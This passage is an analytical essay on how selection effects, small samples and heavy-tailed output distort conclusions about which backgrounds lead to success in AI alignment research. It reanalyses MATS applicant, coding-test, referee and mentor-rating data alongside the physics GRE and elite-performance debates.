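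| Cohort | Completed applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 2% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 2% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 2% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | none |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 25% |

The doctoral share of applicants rose steadily from 20% in cohort 6.0 to 28% in cohort 9.0, then apparently fell to 8%. If these figures are accurate, the number of doctoral applicants halved, from about 360 to about 180, while total applications rose by 70%.

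A change in the form or the coding is a much more likely explanation. In cohort 10.0, a quarter of applicants have no recorded level, and MATS left these blanks out of its chart. The bachelor's share didn't move and the master's share fell by only four points, so the missing quarter is about as large as the drop in the doctoral share. MATS also took current enrolment from a newly explicit question in that cohort, which suggests that the education part of the form had changed. The true doctoral share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the blanks were doctoral applicants, to 33%, if all of them were, and that range is too wide to show a trend.

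MATS's written summary describes applicants as becoming less formally credentialed, with a growing bachelor's share and a modestly shrinking doctoral share. But in the table, the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share rose for three cohorts in a row before a suspicious drop.

If we put these shares into Bayes' rule, the result depends on which cohort's applicants we use. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 20% of the alumni who responded had a PhD. If 20% of applicants had one, as in cohort 6.0, then PhD holders were as likely as others to end up among those respondents. With cohort 9.0's 28%, they were about a third less likely, and with cohort 10.0's 8%, almost three times as likely. Blank fields in a form can therefore change the conclusion we draw from real data, as the change of pool did in the invented example.

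None of these three results deserves any weight. Most of the respondents came through MATS before cohort 6.0, so the table doesn't describe the applicant pool they came from. The survey also asked for degrees already earned, while MATS doesn't say whether its doctoral category for applicants includes people still studying for a doctorate. And the respondents were admitted and answered a questionnaire, which doesn't show that they succeeded as researchers.

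Even with perfect coding, MATS applicants would not include everyone who tried to enter alignment research, because many people go straight to a job, a PhD or another programme without applying. Olah and Christiano had made their names before MATS existed, so they would be on any list of celebrated researchers but not among these applicants. Bayes' rule in counts works only if the successes in the numerator are also counted in the denominator.

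The table also includes people who weren't trying to do alignment research. In cohort 10.0, 445 applicants chose the policy and strategy track and 373 chose technical governance, though some of them also chose technical tracks.

The cohorts can't be added together either, because some people submitted several of the 7,022 total applications. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants to cohort 10.0, about 26%, said they had applied before. Counting one person as three failures and a success would make their background look worse than it is. If people with some backgrounds are more likely to reapply, this would also distort comparisons between backgrounds.

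It is also unclear when a person counts as having "tried" alignment research. Some people only fill in an application, while others spend a year doing research full-time, and the base rate of success will be far lower for applicants than for people who spent that year. Either rate could be useful, as long as it is clear which group it covers.

### What a single case can establish

A single example can refute some claims. Olah's career refutes the claim that nobody can do important alignment research without a degree, regardless of how many people have entered the field. Nanda's career refutes the claim that leading a team at a major lab requires a PhD. This matters because a person who believes that a credential is strictly required may never apply.

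But Olah's case doesn't refute the statement that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, or that a PhD improves the odds. Olah also said that entry was easier when he got in because the field was much smaller, so his case is weak evidence against the claim that labs hiring today require a degree.

Individual cases can also suggest how a path works. Olah thought the main value of the Thiel Fellowship was the approval rather than the money, because the adults in his life had opposed his plans until an outside body backed them. He also described drawbacks that a table of outcomes would leave out. Almost all US work visas require a degree, so he needed the visa for people of extraordinary ability, and he missed the friendships that university makes easier to form.

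His time with Nielsen suggests that close mentoring may be what matters, and that a PhD is one common way to get it. That would explain why people succeed with and without the degree, and why some PhDs seem to help so little. Leike, who took the conventional route, also tells students to find a supervisor with a lot of time for them.

The idea still comes from people who succeeded, and plenty of well-mentored people may not have. Nanda's record as a mentor is unusual because we know roughly how many people he mentored. Wiblin reports that Nanda has mentored about 50 junior researchers, and that seven of them (about 14%) now work at major AI companies. To tell whether the mentoring made a difference, one would need the same figure for similar people who never had a mentor.

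## How selection hides or reverses the effect of a background

Nanda selected his 50 mentees before he taught them anything. A mentor, programme or employer also picked nearly everyone else in the data on alignment researchers, often by looking at the backgrounds whose value a later study tries to measure. Even a complete record of the people they picked can therefore make a helpful background look useless or harmful.

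### Range restriction

Imagine a programme that gives 1,000 applicants a test marked out of 100 and admits the best 100, who all score between 85 and 100. The applicants' scores ran from 20 to 100, so the test could separate strong people from weak ones. Among the fellows only 15 points of difference remain, and these matter little beside everything else that affects a research project. The correlation between score and performance is therefore weaker among the fellows than among the applicants, an effect called range restriction. Its size is given by:

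r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

Here R is the correlation among all applicants and r is the correlation among those admitted. The ratio u compares the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those admitted with the spread among applicants. If R is 0.40 and scores follow a bell curve, admitting the top half gives u = 0.60 and r = 0.25. Admitting the top 10% gives u = 0.41, so:

r = 0.41 × 0.40 / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.17 × 0.16) = 0.18

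An extra point on the test still goes with the same expected gain in performance, but the fellows' scores are closer together.

*Right-Tail Range Restriction*, an article on expertise research, reports that some researchers found no strong link between cognitive ability and skill among experts and concluded that ability plays no role in developing expertise. Critics replied that studies of experts leave out most of the population, and with it most of the variation in ability.

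The formula assumes that the programme chose people on the test alone. Most programmes also read CVs, references and statements, which creates a further problem.

### Collider bias

Suppose a programme has 400 applicants: 100 are good at both coding and writing, 100 only at coding, 100 only at writing and 100 at neither. Among them, the two skills are unrelated. The programme admits everyone who has at least one of the skills. All 100 of the weak coders it admits write well, since they needed one of the skills to get in, but only half of the 200 strong coders do. Someone who studied only the fellows would conclude that good coders tend to be worse writers.

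Downey describes the same mistake with height and jumping in *Jumping to Conclusions*. The two are unrelated in the general population, he writes, but a short person who can't jump probably doesn't play competitive volleyball, so among elite players the shorter ones tend to be the better jumpers. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox or collider bias. A collider is something that two other things both influence, as coding and writing both influence admission here. Looking only at people with a particular value of the collider can inflate, weaken or reverse a relation. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) explains how this affects studies that search for genetic variants linked to disease. If such a study recruits unusually many patients, a variant that raises the risk of the disease will appear to be related to the disease's other causes.

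### Both effects in one model

Suppose a test score and all the other evidence about an applicant are independent, and each correlates 0.40 with later performance. A programme adds the two with equal weight and admits the top 10%.

Measure both on a scale where their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1 among applicants. Their sum then has a variance of 2, which admission cuts to 0.34. The difference between them also has a variance of 2, and admission leaves this alone, because the programme looked only at the sum. Each qualification's variance among those admitted is a quarter of the two added together, and their covariance is a quarter of the first minus the second:

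variance = (0.34 + 2) / 4 = 0.585

covariance = (0.34 − 2) / 4 = −0.415

correlation = −0.415 / 0.585 = −0.71

Two unrelated qualifications now appear strongly negatively correlated. The score's covariance with performance is 0.40 × 0.585 − 0.40 × 0.415, or 0.068. Dividing by the standard deviations of the score (0.76) and of performance (0.86) gives a correlation of about 0.10.

Range restriction alone would have lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.32 (the formula's result for u = 0.76). Collider bias accounts for the rest of the drop. High-scoring fellows tend to have weaker evidence of other kinds, which brings their performance down towards that of lower-scoring fellows.

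In this model, the test is useful despite the correlation of 0.10. The average fellow performs 0.99 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.70 if the programme had used only the other evidence, so the test accounts for nearly a third of the benefit of selection.

### The MATS coding test

Applicants to MATS cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 took the same commercial coding test, from a company called CodeSignal, and mentors later rated the people who got in. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the test scores with both admission and mentor ratings.

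For admission, it uses the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. If two admitted applicants scored 9 and 6, and three rejected ones scored 8, 5 and 3, the admitted applicant scored higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A test unrelated to admission would have an AUC of about 0.5.

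| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Of whom admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

MATS calls this pattern a paradox and considers it one of its most robust findings. It concludes that the test measures something reviewers value but which doesn't carry over into the fellowship, and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

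This doesn't follow directly, because the model shows that even a useful test can look useless after selection. However, the model's test has an AUC of about 0.88 because it counts for half of the decision, and the MATS test evidently counted for less. If the other evidence counts twice as much as the test, the model's AUC falls to 0.74, which is within the range MATS observed. The table below gives the predicted correlation among fellows for each version.

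| True correlation between test and performance, among all applicants | Among fellows, if the test counts equally | Among fellows, if the test counts half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| 0.20 | −0.07 | +0.04 |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.15 |

The three MATS correlations, weighted by cohort size, average −0.09, with a 95% interval from about −0.23 to +0.05. In the more realistic last column, this result is hard to reconcile with a true correlation of 0.40. It is consistent with a useless test and, at the edge of the interval, with a true correlation of 0.20. The ratings are therefore evidence against the test, but weaker evidence than MATS suggests.

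A test with a true correlation of 0.20 would raise the average fellow's performance by about 0.08 standard deviations compared with using the other evidence alone. A useless test with the same weight would lower it by about 0.07, because it would admit some people whose other evidence is weaker. Both effects are small, so it is reasonable to drop the test simply because it takes up the time of hundreds of applicants. But the results don't show that coding ability is irrelevant to alignment research, because all of these fellows were admitted partly for their coding and the data contain no ratings of the people who were turned away.

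The ratings also show signs of collider bias. Mentors rated four qualities separately, and MATS describes the correlations with coding skill as small and inconsistent. But the correlation for "mission alignment", roughly how far a fellow shares the programme's aims, was negative in all three cohorts, at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Strong programmers may care less about AI safety, but we would also expect a negative correlation if reviewers admitted some people for their coding and others for their commitment.

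MATS recorded a score of zero for applicants caught cheating. It probably rejected them for cheating, in which case the zeros raise the AUC whether or not reviewers cared about differences between honest scores.

The summer 2026 cohort has no ratings yet, but MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports an AUC of 0.61 for predicting whether a stream ranked an applicant. This isn't comparable with the earlier figures, because MATS had changed the test and the AUC covers only applicants who reached the final stage.

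How well MATS's composite score predicted rankings in that cohort depended on which applicants were counted. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC for being ranked of 0.82 among all 1,683 empirical-track applicants, but 0.68 among the 791 who went on to apply to particular streams. Range restriction explains part of the drop. The 0.82 is also inflated because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the streams, so most applicants with low composites had no chance of being ranked.

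### An outside test of 87 applicants

Mentors' ratings are a doubtful way to judge a selection method, since nobody knows how reliable they are. The summer 2026 cohort offered another way, because Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that sent promising applicants a five-hour take-home exercise in research engineering. The two companies had designed it without reference to the MATS scoring. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the results of the 87 people who completed the exercise with their earlier MATS scores.

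| Earlier score | Correlation with the take-home result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MATS composite | +0.05 | −0.17 to +0.26 |
| Coding test | +0.15 | −0.08 to +0.36 |
| Software engineering | +0.15 | −0.07 to +0.36 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.05 | −0.15 to +0.25 |
| Mathematics | −0.17 | −0.37 to +0.05 |
| Soft skills | −0.09 | −0.29 to +0.12 |

MATS calls this its cleanest external check and says it found nothing. It also warns that the group was small and range restriction was severe, so the correlations among all applicants would probably be higher. That warning deserves more weight than the null result, because these people had already passed the MATS screening and the stream's own review, and the analysis leaves out anyone who received the exercise but didn't finish it. The coding test's correlation was +0.15, slightly more than the equal-weight model gives for a test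 with a true correlation of 0.40. MATS's overview nevertheless lists the exercise as further evidence that the coding test has no signal, while the write-up describes the result as modest but in the right direction.

Applicants with high mathematics ratings were less likely to score in the top half on the exercise, with an AUC of 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.46). Mathematicians may be worse at research engineering. But the same result would appear if the two abilities were unrelated among all applicants and a strong mathematics rating helped some people pass the screening despite weaker engineering. The 87 results don't show which explanation is correct.

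### The dispute over physics PhDs

Physicists have argued about this problem with far larger samples. Many American doctoral programmes have asked applicants for scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which has general quantitative and verbal tests and a separate physics test. *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (Miller, Zwickl et al., 2019) examines whether these scores predict who finishes a doctorate. It uses records of 3,962 students who started at 24 programmes between 2000 and 2010, about 13% of everyone who began a physics PhD in the United States in those years.

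Miller and colleagues modelled the chance of finishing a PhD from grades, test scores, demographic details and the programme's rank. Undergraduate grades were a significant predictor in all four of their models, and the quantitative test was in two, but the physics and verbal tests were not significant in any. American students at the 90th percentile of the physics test were only about 7% more likely to finish than those at the 10th. Miller and colleagues also pointed out that a minimum physics score excludes women disproportionately. Women were 20% of the Americans who took the test, but only 11% of those who scored above 700, a typical minimum among programmes that published one.

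Weissman accused the study of elementary statistical errors in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019), a comment that *Science Advances* published in 2020. One was collider bias. If the programme in the model above admitted the top half instead of the top 10%, its two independent qualifications would still correlate at −0.47 among those admitted. A student with a low physics score at a top-ranked programme was presumably admitted for something else, such as excellent research experience. By adjusting for a programme's rank, Miller and colleagues were comparing such students with classmates who had high scores but were perhaps weaker in other respects. Weissman also objected that they had combined overlapping tests in one model and treated the lack of a significant effect as if it showed there was no effect.

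In *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria"*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) ran a model without programme rank and got nearly the same estimate for the physics test, with a p-value of 0.06 (just short of the usual threshold for significance). They took this as evidence that collider bias was minimal. But the new model measured each student's score against their programme's average, so it still compared students chosen by the same committee and didn't remove the selection that worried Weissman.

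The estimate isn't obviously negligible either. By their figures, a student 50 percentile points above a classmate had about a third higher odds of finishing, with a 95% interval from no difference to about 80% higher.

Miller and colleagues answer the range restriction objection better for the physics test than for the quantitative test. The middle half of their students spanned 43 percentile points on the physics test, compared with 49 for everyone who took it intending to study physics, so there was little restriction. On the quantitative test the spans were 10 and 22 points. They describe the narrower span as about two-thirds of the wider one, but it is less than half. If those spans are a fair guide to u, the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations, a true correlation of 0.40 would shrink to about 0.19. The quantitative test was still significant in two of the models, so it probably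 matters more among applicants than the study suggests.

In *The usefulness of GRE scores*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Small (2020) objected that whether students finish is a crude outcome measure, and cited a large meta-analysis that found that GRE scores predict finer measures, such as research productivity and faculty ratings.

Weissman has the stronger argument about prediction. Miller and colleagues showed that the scores did little to separate finishers from non-finishers among admitted students, but this doesn't show that committees could ignore the scores and admit equally good students. Their point about whom the cutoffs exclude doesn't depend on the scores being poor predictors, since a test can predict performance and still do more harm than good.

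Whatever replaces a test also selects applicants. *Research "junkification" is caused by researchers, not journals*, which strongly favours testing, complains that psychology programmes have almost entirely stopped using the GRE and now rely on grades, personal statements and recommendation letters. The letters depend on whom an applicant knows.

### Early stars and late developers

A December 2025 paper in *Science* led to a similar dispute about early success. It bears on records in mathematics or programming competitions, which are among the backgrounds people most often discuss in alignment.

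Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers in science, music, chess and sport. They found that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people, and that at the highest adult levels, those who peaked higher had done less well when young. Future Nobel laureates' early papers had less impact than those of nominees who never won. Chess players ranked in the world's top three were 48 rating points stronger at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points weaker at 14. World-class athletes had practised their own sport less, and other sports more, in their early years than national-class athletes.

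The review's own figures show that early excellence is a good sign, even though most adult internationals did not compete internationally as juniors. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18% did so as adults, while 28% of adult internationals had done so as juniors. If 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes reach the junior championships, 180 of them go on to adult ones. Those 180 are 28% of about 640 adult internationals, so the other 460 come from the remaining 99,000, a rate of less than 0.5%. In this example, junior internationals are nearly forty times as likely as the other young athletes to compete internationally as adults. Güllich and colleagues report an odds ratio of 49 from samples of this kind and see no conflict with their other findings.

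The dispute is about the negative relation between early and adult performance at the top. Marginal Revolution's blog post *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the review was conditioning on a collider, and added that short players seem to do pretty well in today's NBA. The researcher Michel Nivard, quoted in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (Punditokraterne, 2025), argued more fully that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, but that looking only at the elite reverses the relation. The negative slope would then be "the mechanical consequence of selection" and no evidence against a causal role for early performance.

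Güllich and colleagues considered whether range restriction might explain their results, but rejected this because it would be at odds with a negative relation. They are right that range restriction only shrinks a correlation and cannot change its sign. However, their answer doesn't deal with collider bias, which can change the sign.

Nivard's argument also has to assume that early performance helps people into the comparison group in some way other than through its relation to adult performance. Otherwise, if early and adult performance follow bell curves and are positively related, choosing people on adult performance alone weakens the relation but doesn't reverse it. The assumption seems plausible for the Nobel nominees. A scientist with a brilliant early reputation might be nominated for somewhat weaker later work, while someone without one would need later work good enough to win.

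The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports the critics with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. In both, selection alone could weaken or reverse the apparent effect of a predictor, and the result depended heavily on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the elite was defined. Selection could therefore have produced the review's findings, but the preprint doesn't prove that it did, and early breadth may still help.

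On a list of celebrated alignment researchers, olympiad medallists might do no better than the others on it, or slightly worse, even if a medal greatly improved the chances that someone entering the field would make the list.

### Selection before anyone applies

People choose whether to apply, and that choice can make one background look better than another. Suppose 1,000 software engineers and 1,000 new graduates have heard of alignment research, and 100 in each group would excel at it. All the graduates apply because they have little to lose. The engineers would have to give up good salaries, so only the confident ones apply. If 60 of the 100 who would excel apply, along with 180 of the other 900, then 25% of the engineers who apply would excel, compared with 10% of the graduates. Applicants with an engineering background are two and a half times as likely to excel, so engineering looks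 like better preparation, even though the same share of each original group would excel.

The MATS selection process provides a small example. About half of the empirical-track applicants in the final stage took a test of research judgement. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 26% of those who took it and 11% of those who didn't. The test may have helped, but the people who took it already had higher composite scores, averaging 2.68 compared with 2.25.

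Money also affects who enters the field. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that, after the programme, fellows saw their publication record and funding as the biggest remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety. People with savings or a supportive family can spend an unpaid year building a publication record. If such people are more common in one discipline, or at one kind of university, some of their advantage will look like an advantage of the discipline or university.

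Some people never hear of the field, or hear of it late. The MATS application asks how long people have been engaged with AI safety and which courses and programmes they have done. It also compares their ranking of AI risks with a reference ranking, as MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes. Someone whose university has an AI safety student group will find these questions easier to answer. In the same cohort, neither the length of engagement nor the number of activities clearly improved predictions of who would be ranked, so the effect on selection is hard to see. But all these applicants had heard of MATS, and the people most hurt by hearing of the field late probably did not apply.

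### Referees and access to mentors

References give the clearest sign that connections matter. Applicants to the summer 2026 cohort could name up to two referees, and MATS used an AI system to sort the referees into categories. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of everyone else. No other category of referee made as much difference. Streams ranked 11.3% of applicants with a referee from academic machine learning, and 7.1% of those without one.

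"Everyone else" includes 412 applicants with no recorded referee, many of whom had probably dropped out or failed the screening before giving one. Without them, the 7.2% rises to 8.9%. The gap is still more than ten points, which could have several explanations. A referee in the field may know what good alignment research looks like and vouch only for people who can do it, in which case the reference is good evidence. The applicant may have learned a lot from working with the referee. Or the streams may trust names they know, and might have rejected an equally able applicant with an unfamiliar referee.

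MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compared mentor ratings of 86 fellows admitted to cohort 9.0. The 32 with a referee at an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other 54, which suggests the references carry some information. However, among the 59 fellows with complete data, knowing about the referee added nothing to the review scores MATS already had. Mentors may also rate people more generously when they know who recommended them.

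Applicants with a referee from academic machine learning were more likely to be ranked in 2026, but the 40 fellows in cohort 9.0 who had such a referee received lower ratings than the other 46, averaging 7.18 compared with 7.67. If reviewers favour applicants with such referees, they will admit some whose other evidence is weaker, and fellows without one will have had to be better to get in. The cohorts differ and the groups are small, so this may be chance, but selection would produce the same pattern. Someone who saw only the ratings might conclude that academic machine learning is poor preparation for alignment research.

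MATS recommends showing reviewers more prominently whether an applicant has a referee in AI safety, and calls this the easiest indicator to obtain of whether a person is in the field. Having such a referee does predict rankings. But if applicants with one rank higher partly because of familiarity, the change would make it even harder for capable strangers to get in, and the next cohort's data would appear to confirm that strangers do worse.

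Mentors can supervise only a few people, so who gets one matters a great deal. Suppose two universities each produce 1,000 entrants, equally able on average. The first has an alignment group, and 200 of its entrants find a mentor, compared with 40 from the second. At both universities, 25% of entrants with a mentor succeed, while 2.5% of those without one do.

| | First university | Second university |
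|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with a mentor | 50 of 200 | 10 of 40 |
| Succeeded without a mentor | 20 of 800 | 24 of 960 |
| Succeeded overall | 70 of 1,000 (7.0%) | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) |

Graduates of the first university succeed twice as often, although it taught them no more about research. Whether a student should go there depends on why its graduates find mentors. If being on campus introduces people to mentors, going there would improve the student's chances for as long as mentors keep recruiting there. If the mentors and students come from the same social circle and would have met anyway, an outsider who enrolled would gain nothing.

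Comparing only people who found a mentor solves the problem in this example, since their success rate is 25% at both universities. The rates match because mentors here chose without regard to ability. If the 40 from the second university had to be exceptional for a mentor to notice them, more than 25% of them would succeed, and the university with worse access to mentors would appear to produce better researchers.

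## Small samples and changing cohorts

Choosing fellows by lottery would remove these selection effects, but MATS cohorts would still be small. In cohort 7.0, only 57 fellows had both a coding-test score and a mentor's rating. Each group in the alumni survey has between 4 and 20 people.

### What 57 people can show

For a correlation near zero, the 95% confidence interval is roughly:

r ± 1.96 / √n

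The 95% margin of error for a correlation is roughly 1.96 / √n, where n is the number of people, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its average. In a cohort of 57 people, the margin is 1.96 / 7.55, or 0.26. The coding test's correlation of −0.11 with ratings in that cohort could therefore reflect a true value anywhere from −0.37 to +0.15.

Someone planning a study can turn this around and ask how many people it takes to find a correlation of a given size. The usual target is an 80% chance that a real correlation will be statistically significant, meaning far enough from zero that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The number needed is:

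n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 2.80 is the 1.96 from the interval plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. If the true correlation is 0.2, z is 0.203 and the study needs 194 people. It would need 85 people for a correlation of 0.3 and 783 for a correlation of 0.1.

A study of 57 people has about a 32% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. In a group that size, only correlations beyond about 0.26 count as significant, so anyone who hears only about the significant results will think the trait matters at least 30% more than it does.

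For success rates, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Researchers would need about 350 people with each background to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 40% at the 5% significance level. MATS has had about 446 fellows. If a fifth of them have a PhD, as did a fifth of the alumni who answered its 2024 survey, the comparison is between 89 people and 357. Even with perfect records on all of them, the chance of detecting that difference would be about 40%.

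A study of all 446 fellows has no sampling error as a description of what happened to them. But most people who ask about backgrounds want to advise or choose the next entrant, and for that purpose past fellows are a sample, so sampling error applies.

Small groups also produce large differences by chance. When MATS compared cohort 9.0's ratings by type of referee, fellows with a referee from academic science outside machine learning had the highest average, 7.90, compared with 7.38 for everyone else. Only nine fellows had such a referee, so this is weak evidence for recruiting physicists and biologists. Judging by the spread of ratings in that cohort, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to +1.3. If a mentor had rated just one of these fellows three points lower, the lead would have shrunk from 0.52 to 0.19.

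### How well applications predicted mentors' ratings

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses regression to find the weighted sum of several facts about each fellow that best fits the ratings. It reports R², the share of the variation in ratings that this sum accounts for.

R² is almost never zero, even for useless predictors. With only two fellows, a straight line through the two points fits perfectly, so shoe size would "explain" all of the difference between their ratings. With more fellows, each useless predictor still picks up a little of the variation by luck. If there are k useless predictors and n people, the average R² is:

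k / (n − 1)

MATS lists its predictors but doesn't give a total. It lists five for every cohort: the coding-test score, the level of education, and three counts of skills, namely those that a language model judged the applicant to be familiar with, to have applied, or to be expert in. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 it adds four more, for a total of nine: reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The last column below applies the standard correction for the number of predictors.

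| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | R² reported | Average R² from useless predictors | Corrected R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In cohort 7.0, the application data predicted no better than random numbers. In 9.0, useless predictors would match the reported figure about one time in ten. Only the result for 8.0 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, with a probability below 1%.

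MATS describes using the language model to sort skills in old applications from 8.0 and 9.0, but not from 7.0, so the first regression may have had only two predictors. Chance would then give 0.04, and the reported 0.08 would still not be significant. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* also gives different sample sizes for the same three regressions (37, 58 and 55). With 58 fellows instead of 67, the result for 8.0 would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

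MATS concludes that application data explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings. Its figures of 34% and 26% are above that threshold, but the corrected figures are below it.

MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* gives a clearer answer with a smaller set of regressions, which test the four reviewers' scores separately from the three skill counts.

| Predictors | Cohort 8.0 (86 fellows) | Average by chance | Cohort 9.0 (59 fellows) | Average by chance |
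|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers' scores | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Three skill counts | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

After correction, the reviewers' scores account for about 12% of the variation in both cohorts, a correlation of about 0.35. The correlation is probably real, and it may be higher among all applicants because of range restriction. The skill counts, which come closest to a plain description of someone's background, predict barely better than chance. MATS warns that the counts are a crude version of the scoring it used in 2026, so this result doesn't show that the full scoring fails too.

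### Predicting who will publish

MATS also tried to predict which fellows would publish at least one paper after the programme, one possible measure of success. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs from 0.72 to 0.78. MATS calls this moderate signal but warns that the AUCs are probably too high, because it measured them on the same people it had used to fit the predictions.

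A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose all the predictors are useless. The fellows who published will still differ from the others on each predictor by accident, and the regression gives each predictor a weight in whichever direction the accident went. The accidental gaps therefore add up instead of cancelling out. If n₁ fellows published and n₂ didn't, the expected result is about:

AUC = Φ(√(k × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) / 2))

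Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean. With five predictors and cohort 6.0's 26 fellows who published and 16 who didn't, this is Φ(0.50), or 0.69.

| Cohort | Fellows | Published | AUC reported | 95% interval | AUC from useless predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.94 | 0.75 |
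| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.74 |

The reported AUCs are about what random numbers would produce. A model tested on the people it was fitted to will nearly always score above 0.5, so finding all four intervals above 0.5 is little evidence of a real relation.

The comparison assumes that MATS had the full list of predictors for every cohort. If it had only the coding test and education for 6.0 and 7.0, useless predictors would give AUCs between 0.6 and 0.7 for those cohorts, and the reported figures would look a little better. However, MATS had to fill in missing entries with averages, because dropping incomplete records removed most of the fellows in the earlier cohorts.

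MATS found that the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record contributed most to the predictions in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. This is believable, because people who have already published know how to do it. But the regression for 8.0 fitted nine weights to 21 people, so these results add very little to common sense.

### When a few people produce much of the value

A fellow who publishes one minor paper counts the same in these figures as one who opens up a new line of research. Mentors' ratings average about 7.3 out of 10, so nobody can score even one and a half times the average. If a few people do work worth ten or a hundred times as much as other people's, these measures can't show it.

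Output of this kind is heavy-tailed, meaning a few people produce a large share of the total. Under Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about scientific publishing, the number of authors who write n papers falls as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Counting authors with up to ten papers, that makes 155 authors and 294 papers. The nine authors with six or more papers are 6% of the group and wrote 23% of the papers.

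The share held by the top 1% depends a great deal on what is measured. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* reviewed evidence from many occupations. Among scientists with long careers, the most prolific 1% write about 4% of the papers, hardly more than the 3.7% of output produced by the top 1% of cooks and workers in similar jobs. The most cited 1% of these scientists receive about 7% of the citations. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the value. Nobody has measured where alignment research falls in this range.

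Suppose research output is very uneven, with an exceptional 2% of researchers producing 100 units of value each and everyone else producing 1. Take 50 people from each of two equally good backgrounds. A group with no exceptional researchers averages 1.0, a group with one averages about 3.0, and a group with two averages about 5.0. The groups contain the same number of exceptional researchers only 31% of the time. In 27% of cases, one group has exactly one and the other has none, so one background appears about three times as productive as the other.

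The sample needed depends on the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the average. To detect a 20% difference in average output between two groups, each must contain about:

n = 2 × (2.80 × CV / 0.20)² = 392 × CV²

Daniel and Todd give the coefficients for the first three rows below.

| Output | CV | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks and similar jobs | 0.32 | 40 |
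| Papers over a long scientific career | 0.63 | 150 |
| Citations over a long scientific career | 1.06 | 440 |
| The invented example above | 4.65 | 8,500 |

Counting exceptional people directly doesn't solve the problem. If a background doubled the chance of being exceptional from 2% to 4%, showing this would take about 1,140 people with the background and as many without it, but McAleese counted only about 600 people in the whole technical field.

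### Identifying exceptional people in advance

A heavy tail in past results may be pure luck. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) points out that lottery winnings are heavy-tailed even though every ticket has the same chance of winning. Background matters for the tail only if traits observable beforehand predict who will end up in it.

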